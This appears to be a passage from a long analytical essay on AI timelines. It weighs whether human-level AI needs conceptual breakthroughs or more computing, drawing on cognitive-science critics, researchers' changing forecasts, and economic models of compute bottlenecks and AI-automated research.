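Results on intuitive physics are similarly mixed. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which was impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen, and checked which clip produced the larger prediction error. The impossible clip did so in 98 per cent of pairs on one test and in 60 to 70 per cent on two others, where guessing would give 50. Even a version trained on only a week's worth of video did better than chance. The team, which included Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence, took this as evidence that such knowledge does not need to be built in.

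Another test from Meta that year, IntPhys 2, used more complicated scenes. Most models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA's success shows that a network can learn from video alone some of what babies know, but the learning did not carry over to these scenes, which people find easy.

The BabyLM Challenge limits competitors to training language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters while growing up. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round in 2023, report that the winning networks outscored models trained on trillions of words in the contest's tests of grammar and fairly simple comprehension. No network trained on so little text has been able to write programs or hold a long conversation, so training on trillions of words provides a great deal besides grammar.

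Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or of other people's intentions, although psychologists had proposed that children need both to learn their first words.

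### Impossible or only inefficient?

Advocates of scale reply to the cognitive scientists that networks can learn the missing abilities given enough data. Lake and colleagues considered this in 2016 and were "not sure it is a realistic" hope. They suspected that the right representations might require changes to the architecture itself, which training doesn't alter, however much data there is. Their doubt that this was possible has held up poorly, since ordinary training on text and video has produced much of what they listed. In their defense, the architecture did change in the meantime with the invention of the Transformer, but nobody designed it around objects, agents or causes.

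Most of their article was about efficiency, and that part has held up better. They said that people master *Frostbite* in minutes, but never that DQN's successors could not master it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from at least 100 million games against itself, while they estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. The "jump" experiment likewise measured how many examples a network needs. Marcus made claims about both ability and efficiency. He held that networks without variables cannot extend some rules at all, and that innate structure would help AI learn faster.

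The size of the efficiency gap depends partly on how much earlier learning one counts. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, seemingly as quickly as a person, but it has already been trained on trillions of words. Counting what a person learned in childhood narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Some researchers, including Zador, would also count evolution, but it is hard to convert half a billion years of evolution into an equivalent number of words.

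Critics answer that a network that needs vastly more data than a child may have reached the same skill by a different mechanism. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations inside the network, and a test of answers measures only the behaviour. The difference can matter in practice. Someone who knows the rule for "repeat" can handle nine repetitions as easily as eight, while a network fitted to many examples may fail on cases just beyond them, and its developers might not discover the failure until a user encounters it.

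The two kinds of claim have very different implications for when AI will arrive. If an ability is impossible without the right architecture, no amount of computing power will produce it. But hardware forecasters could have allowed for a network that merely needs, say, a thousand times as much data as a better design of the same size. The extra data would delay the ability by about ten doublings of computing power, or sixteen years at Nordhaus's pace, and less if developers spend more money.

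This calculation assumes that the extra data exist. A faster computer can generate more data by playing more games of Go, or by attempting more mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. But if a hospital has treated only forty patients with a rare disease, more chips will not provide data on more patients. A system that has to learn from those forty needs either relevant knowledge from elsewhere or a better way of learning.

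## Does human-level AI await conceptual breakthroughs?

John McCarthy never gave up his view that AI needed new ideas rather than faster computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said most AI researchers believed that human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

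McCarthy thought that programmers had to understand an "intellectual mechanism" before they could program it. His example was Go, which computers still played very badly. He suggested that people play Go by dividing a position into parts, analysing each part, and then considering how the parts affect one another, whereas programs analysed the whole board at once. Chess programs also lacked this mechanism, but compensated with thousands or even millions of times as much computation. He complained that competition had replaced science in computer chess, and compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

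AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, although nobody had programmed McCarthy's mechanism into it. But McCarthy also held that if a computer needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers don't understand the mechanisms involved. AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors, so by that standard its win does not count against him. His claim about old computers is just as hard to refute, because failing to find a brilliant program for a 1977 machine does not show that none exists.

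His claims about learning were riskier. He wrote that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading, and that nearly all learning systems had "very limited abilities to represent information". Language models now learn mostly by reading. Whether that took a fundamental idea depends on whether inventions such as the Transformer count as one.

Marvin Minsky made a similar argument about memory. His 1994 *Scientific American* article cited experiments in which nobody could learn faster than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, someone who studied 12 hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. The largest Llama 3 model takes up about 2,000 times as much space, though it stores far more facts than any one person knows. Minsky, who said in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", thought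 the real obstacle was common sense, such as knowing that you can pull something with a string but can't push it.

### Deutsch's single idea and Russell's list

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thought the missing idea was philosophical. His essay *Creative Blocks* (shortened version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. Deutsch was sure AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

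Deutsch thought that programs lacked the creativity to produce new explanations. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then looking for mistakes in their guesses, rather than by deriving them from observations. Deutsch thought that a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was as hopeless as treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Yet he found it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", because whatever separates people from chimpanzees must fit into a small difference in DNA. This argument has the same weakness as Nielsen's estimate, since the missing idea might be useless without everything that people and chimpanzees share. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) still argued that an AGI must be free to make its own conjectures.

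Developers have since trained language models in much the way Deutsch called hopeless, by having them predict text and then rewarding correct answers. Some of these models have found new mathematical proofs. Deutsch could reply that a proof is not an explanation, or that the creative part was already in the human writing the models learned from. The second reply is testable in principle, but only if he says what model output would change his mind.

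Readers argued about the essay on the forum LessWrong, in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One commenter said that creativity is just search, since a program could generate random hypotheses, work out their consequences and check them against the data. In this view, only the engineering problem of making the program efficient would remain. Another replied that one could say the same of a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. I think the reply is right, because the difficulty is knowing which hypotheses to try first, and calling creativity search does not help with that.

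Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more specific. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that software was holding AI back, and that nobody knew how to make a really intelligent machine, even one the size of the universe. He expected this to take several more breakthroughs. Machines would have to understand language and have common sense. They would have to learn cumulatively, as physicists did for centuries before they could detect gravitational waves. They would also have to discover useful high-level actions, so that they could plan a trip without planning every finger movement, and work out which lines of thought were worth pursuing.

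Language models have made much progress on the first item. They also learn many high-level actions from text, because people have already named most of the useful ones, such as "book a flight". Developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, drop the ones that fail and try others, which is at least a crude way of managing thought. Cumulative learning has been the hardest of the four. Despite these advances, Russell in 2025 called the huge investment in scaling without understanding "misplaced", according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

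### How would anyone count the missing breakthroughs?

A conceptual breakthrough, in the sense these critics need, is a new idea about how intelligence works that nobody could have reached by enlarging existing methods. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost every idea, because with unlimited computing even random guessing would eventually work. A more useful test is how much computing an idea saves, and how long hardware would take to make up the difference. At Nordhaus's pace, an idea that cuts the computing needed by a factor of 100 saves about ten years, and one that cuts it by a factor of a million saves about 32. A hardware forecaster can treat the lack of either idea as a delay. An idea that cuts it by a factor of 10^30 would be a breakthrough in McCarthy's sense, because hardware would take about 158 years to make up the difference, if it could improve for that long.

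Nobody can measure this saving for an idea that nobody has had, so people decide afterwards whether an idea was a breakthrough, and they can classify it however they like. Suppose a critic said in 2023 that language models needed a breakthrough to solve hard mathematical problems. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by trial and error to reason at length before it answers. The critic could call o1's training the breakthrough and say he was right. Or he could call it engineering, since language models and learning by trial and error already existed, and say the breakthrough is still to come. If he can choose between these answers afterwards, nothing can refute him. Optimists can avoid refutation too, by describing every new idea as routine scaling.

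In his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine the goal of AI so that humans would still do part of the work.

A fair test has to fix the ability, the permitted methods and the standard of success in advance. For example, a critic might predict that no Transformer trained on text and on problems with checkable answers, however large, will improve as much in six months on a job as a new employee does. If one did, the critic would be wrong. If such models still fell short after developers made them a thousand times larger, the critic would have good evidence that something was missing, though it could be more than one thing.

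In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed how many steps to human-level AI were missing. He said that people in his field often know exactly what would solve a problem but have no idea how to solve it, and that even the best of them cannot tell how far away the answer is. Forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, commented that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. He agreed that Moore's law cannot predict when breakthroughs will come, but he thought that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, when they were only five years away.

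Russell tells a similar story about atomic energy. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, after reading about the speech, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is selective, because power from nuclear fusion has looked a few decades away since the 1950s. Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on such cases, and it applies equally to people who are sure that AI is close. Aaronson's remarks about not seeing how far away human-level AI is support giving no date rather than a late one.

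Even a correct count would not give a date. Suppose that each breakthrough takes ten years on average and is equally likely to come in any year until somebody makes it. If one is missing, there is about a one in four chance that it comes within three years, and more than a one in three chance that it takes over ten. If three are missing and each depends on the one before, the average wait is 30 years, give or take 17. If researchers can work on all three at once, the average is

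10 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) ≈ 18 years.

A forecaster also needs to know how often breakthroughs happen and whether they have to come in order. The ten-year figure is made up, and nobody has a much better estimate.

### Why Hofstadter changed his mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, used to mock Kurzweil and Moravec. In 2007 he told *American Scientist* that their books were like good food blended with dog excrement, which made it impossible to sort the good ideas from the bad. The following year, Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quoted him as preferring a world where computers were "still very very stupid". He still thought they were in June 2022, when he described in *The Economist* how GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, answered "October 2016" when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for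 the second time.

A year later, in Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he had thought of AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly. He had expected this to take hundreds of years and had never imagined that computers would overtake people. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, and later ones translated, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry.

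His second reason was about meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences. He decided its words meant nothing, because nothing connected them to the world. He thought words acquire meaning when a system uses them in a way that consistently tracks real things. By 2023 he thought chatbots did this often enough that he had to concede that their words had some meaning, and therefore that they had some ideas and did some thinking. He knew they still produced nonsense. ChatGPT had offered him a proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false when *n* = 1.

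The way the networks work also surprised Hofstadter. His books explain the self as a loop in which a system represents itself, but signals pass through a language model's layers in only one direction. He told Kim that he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and that perhaps the human mind was less complex than he had believed. He slightly overstated the contrast, because a language model produces one token at a time and takes everything it has written so far as input for the next, which creates a loop through the text.

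Hofstadter had always accepted that computers could match people in principle. He changed his mind about the timing, and his new guesses ranged from five years to no idea. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so the change was less sudden than it looked. He still criticised the technology, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* covers his complaints and his fears. A famous man changing his mind is not strong evidence in itself, but Hofstadter had published a theory of what a mind needs and then saw systems succeed that nobody had designed to fit it.

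Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, changed his mind at about the same time. In May 2023 he said he used to think AI would overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer did. He had long assumed that better AI would have to learn more like the brain does. But GPT-4 seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, so he began to suspect that backpropagation was a better way to learn than the brain's.

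### What researchers now say is missing

Many researchers still expect more breakthroughs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025), and 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

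Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, although TechSpot reported the result as the opinion of 76 per cent of 475 researchers. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025) gives 36 per cent for another topic. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the result is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have stronger opinions about AGI than their colleagues.

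The wording is also ambiguous. One respondent might take "scaling up current AI approaches" to mean training the same model on more text, while another might include the improvements that companies make every month. Another of the survey's results now looks less plausible. Nearly 62 per cent of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. In July 2025, four months after publication, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a symbolic solver. Mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but symbolic methods ought to have a particular advantage there.

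Ilya Sutskever is a more surprising sceptic, because as OpenAI's chief scientist he did as much as anyone to promote scaling. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He said that training text was running out, and he did not believe that making everything a hundred times bigger would transform AI. He thought the main thing missing was generalisation. Models do very well on tests, but they may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and does worse in a later career than one who practised for 100. He still expected AI that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

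Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen in an environment. In 2026 he continued to argue that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has seen

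16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. The comparison shows that text leaves out a great deal, but it exaggerates how much that matters. Most of what the eye sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any visual data. LeCun also wants to train neural networks by prediction, but he disagrees about what they should predict, so his view gives little support to the claim that deep learning itself is the mistake.

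Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to the optimists. He has said that AGI may need only one or two more breakthroughs, and in February 2026 he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses of current systems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in 2025, arguing that existing algorithms could automate most office work without improvement if companies collected the right data. Automating office work is a lower standard than AGI, so Douglas and Hassabis may disagree less than they seem to. Most of these people also have money at stake. Anthropic's business depends on scaling, while Sutskever and LeCun have raised money to pursue other approaches.

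### Evidence on the missing abilities

The gaps cited most often are long-term planning, continual learning and an understanding of cause and effect. The AAAI's panel identified all three, along with the lack of a humanlike structured memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

Planning has improved fastest. LeCun used to argue that language models were bound to fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each step has a probability *e* of going irretrievably wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps is

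(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If the error rate per step, *e*, were 1 per cent, a model would complete 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model in May 2026. If each minute of human work counts as one step, *e* fell from about 16 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. LeCun's formula is correct, but *e* is not fixed, partly because models have learned to notice and correct their mistakes. The trend does not show that a model could run a project for a year, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

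The evidence on cause and effect is harder to interpret. The AAAI report says that passive systems typically learn only which things go together, while a robot can act and see what happens. It adds that a body is sufficient for learning causes but not necessary. A coding agent can also experiment, by changing one line of a program and running it again to find out what caused a bug. This teaches it little about how a glass breaks, though, and models that learn from video still have trouble with complicated physical scenes.

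Continual learning is the most serious of the three gaps. Developers normally fix a model's weights at the end of training, so it does not learn from its work as an employee does. They can adjust the weights later, but new lessons tend to overwrite old ones because the same weights store both. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write notes on a passage and then train on them. It then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

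Most AI agents work around their lack of lasting memory by keeping written notes and rereading them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2026 that continual learning might prove unnecessary, since a model that already knows a great deal can pick up the details of a job from a long prompt. This could work well for facts, such as which customer dislikes phone calls, but it may work less well for skills, since nobody learns the violin by rereading notes. A good test would be to keep an agent in the same job for six months and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first.

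## Does cheap computing speed up the discovery of AI software?

Researchers will probably look for whatever is still missing from AI by running experiments on computers. This gives optimists their strongest reply to the software bottleneck objection. If faster computers help people find the right program as well as run it, hardware trends are at least some evidence about when they will find it.

### Thirty years at the same speed

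Moravec used this idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept using machines that ran at roughly 1 MIPS. Their funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so they bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. A 1-MIPS machine cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. Moravec also blamed a lingering belief, which McCarthy held, that the early machines should have been fast enough. After 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. By then programs could read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

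Chess is a rough control for this explanation. Computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines throughout those thirty years, and chess programs improved steadily until one beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec credited a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore, along with "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error". But chess is unusually well suited to trial and error because every game ends in a clear result, which programmers don't have when they try to give a program common sense.

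In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also blamed hardware for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought that computers with the power of an insect's brain could never have produced human-level AI, so their failure was poor evidence about later machines. He expected the software to come from a few learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and plenty of sensory input, and guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the rules and architecture by 2012.

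Removing hardware as a cause of failure does not guarantee success, though. Bostrom noted in 2005 that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. In 2008 he put the chance of superhuman AI by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, made the argument more precise. He wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He argued that more computing would still help, because it gives researchers a better tool for finding algorithms and lets them use less efficient ones. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain the cortex soon enough to be useful, and guessed that machine learning researchers would build something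 to fill its role within ten years.

Legg thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could be so sure when people with similar knowledge, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Tenenbaum later helped Lake write the list of ingredients that neural networks lacked. Legg has kept to his forecast. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds that by 2028 an AI agent will handle the mental tasks most people can do.

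### How computing helps people find methods

A researcher with a faster computer can try more ideas. Legg had read a paper in which graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, trained a kind of deep network about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported speedups of up to 70 times in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. A researcher who tests one idea at a time can run about 17 tests a year if each takes three weeks, and 365 if each takes a day.

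In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet. They trained it for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. If an ordinary processor had been 70 times slower, a single run would have taken about a year, and they needed many runs to settle on a design.

Faster computers also make wasteful methods practical. Moravec's example was EQP, a program that proved a conjecture in algebra in 1996 after mathematicians had failed for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so it would have needed nearly five years on the 1-MIPS computers of the 1980s. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues likewise relied on fast hardware, using GPUs to train large neural networks on a constant supply of distorted copies of handwritten digits. They skipped the special preparation that many researchers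 then thought deep networks needed before backpropagation would work well. Their system got only 0.35 per cent of the test digits wrong, a record at the time.

Some methods look useless until somebody tries them on a large enough system. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave models examples of arithmetic problems solved step by step. The examples raised the score of a model with 540 billion weights from 18 to 57 per cent on school mathematics problems, but a model with 8 billion weights dropped from 5 to 4 per cent. A researcher who could afford only the small model would have given up on an idea that later became central to training models to reason. Bostrom made a similar mistake in 1998, when he wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well.

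Computers can do some of the search for better AI software themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. It found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1 per cent. Such a search needs a quick and reliable score, and its gains may soon reach a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, further work can at most double the code's speed.

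Finally, success on cheap hardware attracts people and money. A few months after AlexNet's win, Google paid $44 million for a new company with no products, founded by AlexNet's three inventors. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

### When the hardware comes first

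Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware had improved AI performance, and found that the link was weak in many fields. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that hardware had brought impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software had often brought bigger ones. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically.

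Moravec's history weakens this comparison, because AI programs got almost none of the increase in computing power before 1990. Even so, twenty years of annual doubling after 1990 would have made their computers a million times faster by 2010, and AI was still far from human level. Sandberg thought this was partly because researchers must finish one experiment before they can design the next. GPUs cut the wait for results from weeks to a day, so this part of the bottleneck was a shortage of hardware, but people still need as much time as before to think of a good experiment.

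If AI software arrives after the hardware needed to run it, there will be spare computing power, which Sandberg called a "hardware overhang". Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and that the first human-level AIs might therefore think far faster than people. Sandberg worried that AI arriving this suddenly would leave societies unprepared and tempt developers to neglect safety. He raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but could not see who would want to.

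Deep learning has produced something like an overhang, though in a way he did not describe. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, while using it takes about two. The computation used to train the largest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore be enough for the model to read or write 45 trillion. If the training took two months, the same chips could handle nearly nine million tokens a second, enough for more than 800,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Real systems run fewer copies because they use chips less efficiently when generating text than when training. But a company that needs all its chips to train a model can still run many copies of it afterwards, so AI could arrive in large numbers even if hardware had limited its development.

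The kind of hardware matters as well as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better. Researchers had backpropagation and image-recognising networks by the end of the 1980s. But these networks rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, which the processors of the time did poorly, so they lost out to other methods for two decades. Chip makers then developed GPUs for video games, and these happened to be good at this kind of multiplication. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in YouTube videos. The next year, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

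Hooker's history partly supports the optimists, because it describes a good idea that succeeded only once suitable hardware existed. It also shows why Moravec's MIPS figures could not be used to predict when the discovery would happen, since that depended on a market for games. And it raises the possibility that a better approach to AI exists but runs badly on GPUs. If so, cheaper GPUs would help researchers refine today's methods but would not bring them much closer to the better approach.

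Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the idea of a fixed hardware target in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that knowledge and computation can replace each other. People who understand intelligence well could build it on a modest computer, while people who understand it poorly would need an enormous one. The brain's speed tells us what evolution's design needs, which may be far more or far less than an engineer's design will need. Let *C*(*t*) be the computing that developers can afford in year *t*, and let *N*(*t*) be the amount they would need with the knowledge they have by then. Human-level AI becomes possible when

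*C*(*t*) ≥ *N*(*t*).

The date when *C* reaches *N* can't be calculated from *C* alone, because *N* can change too. Suppose *N* is now a million times *C*. If *N* stays fixed and *C* grows by 55 per cent a year, the pace Nordhaus measured, *C* will reach *N* in about 32 years. If better methods also halve *N* every year, it will take about 12 years.

Yudkowsky's main target, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had allowed for some of this. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two or three years, and she spread her estimate of it over many powers of ten. Yudkowsky objected mainly to her starting estimates, several of which were based on the brain or evolution. If *N* falls steadily, a forecaster can still get a rough date from experience with actual AI systems. But this is harder if, as the optimists argue, computing helps researchers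 find better methods, because *N* then depends on *C*.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Hanson asked Moravec in 1998 how progress depended on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Economists now study this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between the two, the measure Demirer and colleagues used for AI output and human effort. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing to staff when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. A common formula for research effort is

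*F* = (½*K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *K* is computing for experiments, *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and *σ* is the elasticity.

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, and a company then uses AI to multiply its research labour by 100 without buying more chips for experiments. If *σ* is 2, research effort becomes (½ + ½ × 10)² ≈ 30, because the extra researchers can largely make up for the shortage of experiments, for example by designing them more carefully. If *σ* is ½, research effort becomes only 1 / (½ + ½ × 0.01) ≈ 1.98, and no number of researchers could raise it above 2, because they would mostly be waiting for computers.

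This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that, shortly after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also from Forethought, Davidson nevertheless calls a shortage of computing the best objection to such an explosion.

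Whitfill and Wu put *F* into an idea production function to work out when the objection succeeds. If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as AI advances. They consider this implausible, because even a fixed staff of human researchers would then produce an explosion. If *σ* is above 1, there is no ceiling, and an explosion is possible if the number of AI researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

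They then estimated *σ* from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by greatly increasing their computing per employee, computing can probably replace researchers fairly easily. The estimate of *σ* was 2.58.

But a researcher may need experiments close in size to the company's best model, and each of those gets more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

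The data are too weak to decide between these answers. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had data on how computing was split between research and training for only one company in one year, so they assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. The second calculation therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. The first result is also fragile, because calculating the price of computing differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1.

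Much depends on whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models, because where they do, clever researchers can get a lot from a few chips. With step-by-step prompting, the effect in the small model was the opposite of the effect in large ones. Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research and leaves the shortage of computing for experiments to future work.

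### When chips do the research

Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI contributed almost nothing to AI research before 2025, but its contribution is no longer negligible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company can now get research labour directly from its chips, although a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

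Cunningham and colleagues also cite two measures from *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's Claude models, beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time at making research decisions, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models released in 2025. Neither figure measures how much faster the research as a whole is going. If people or experiments limit the rest of the work, engineers can merge far more code without speeding up the research much.

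Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback from AI capability to research effort would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed human staff and a fixed supply of chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, so effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady. A 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

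The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025 along with its first coding agent. Staff at Anthropic estimated in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all that gain came over those 16 points, it was about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high, but they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

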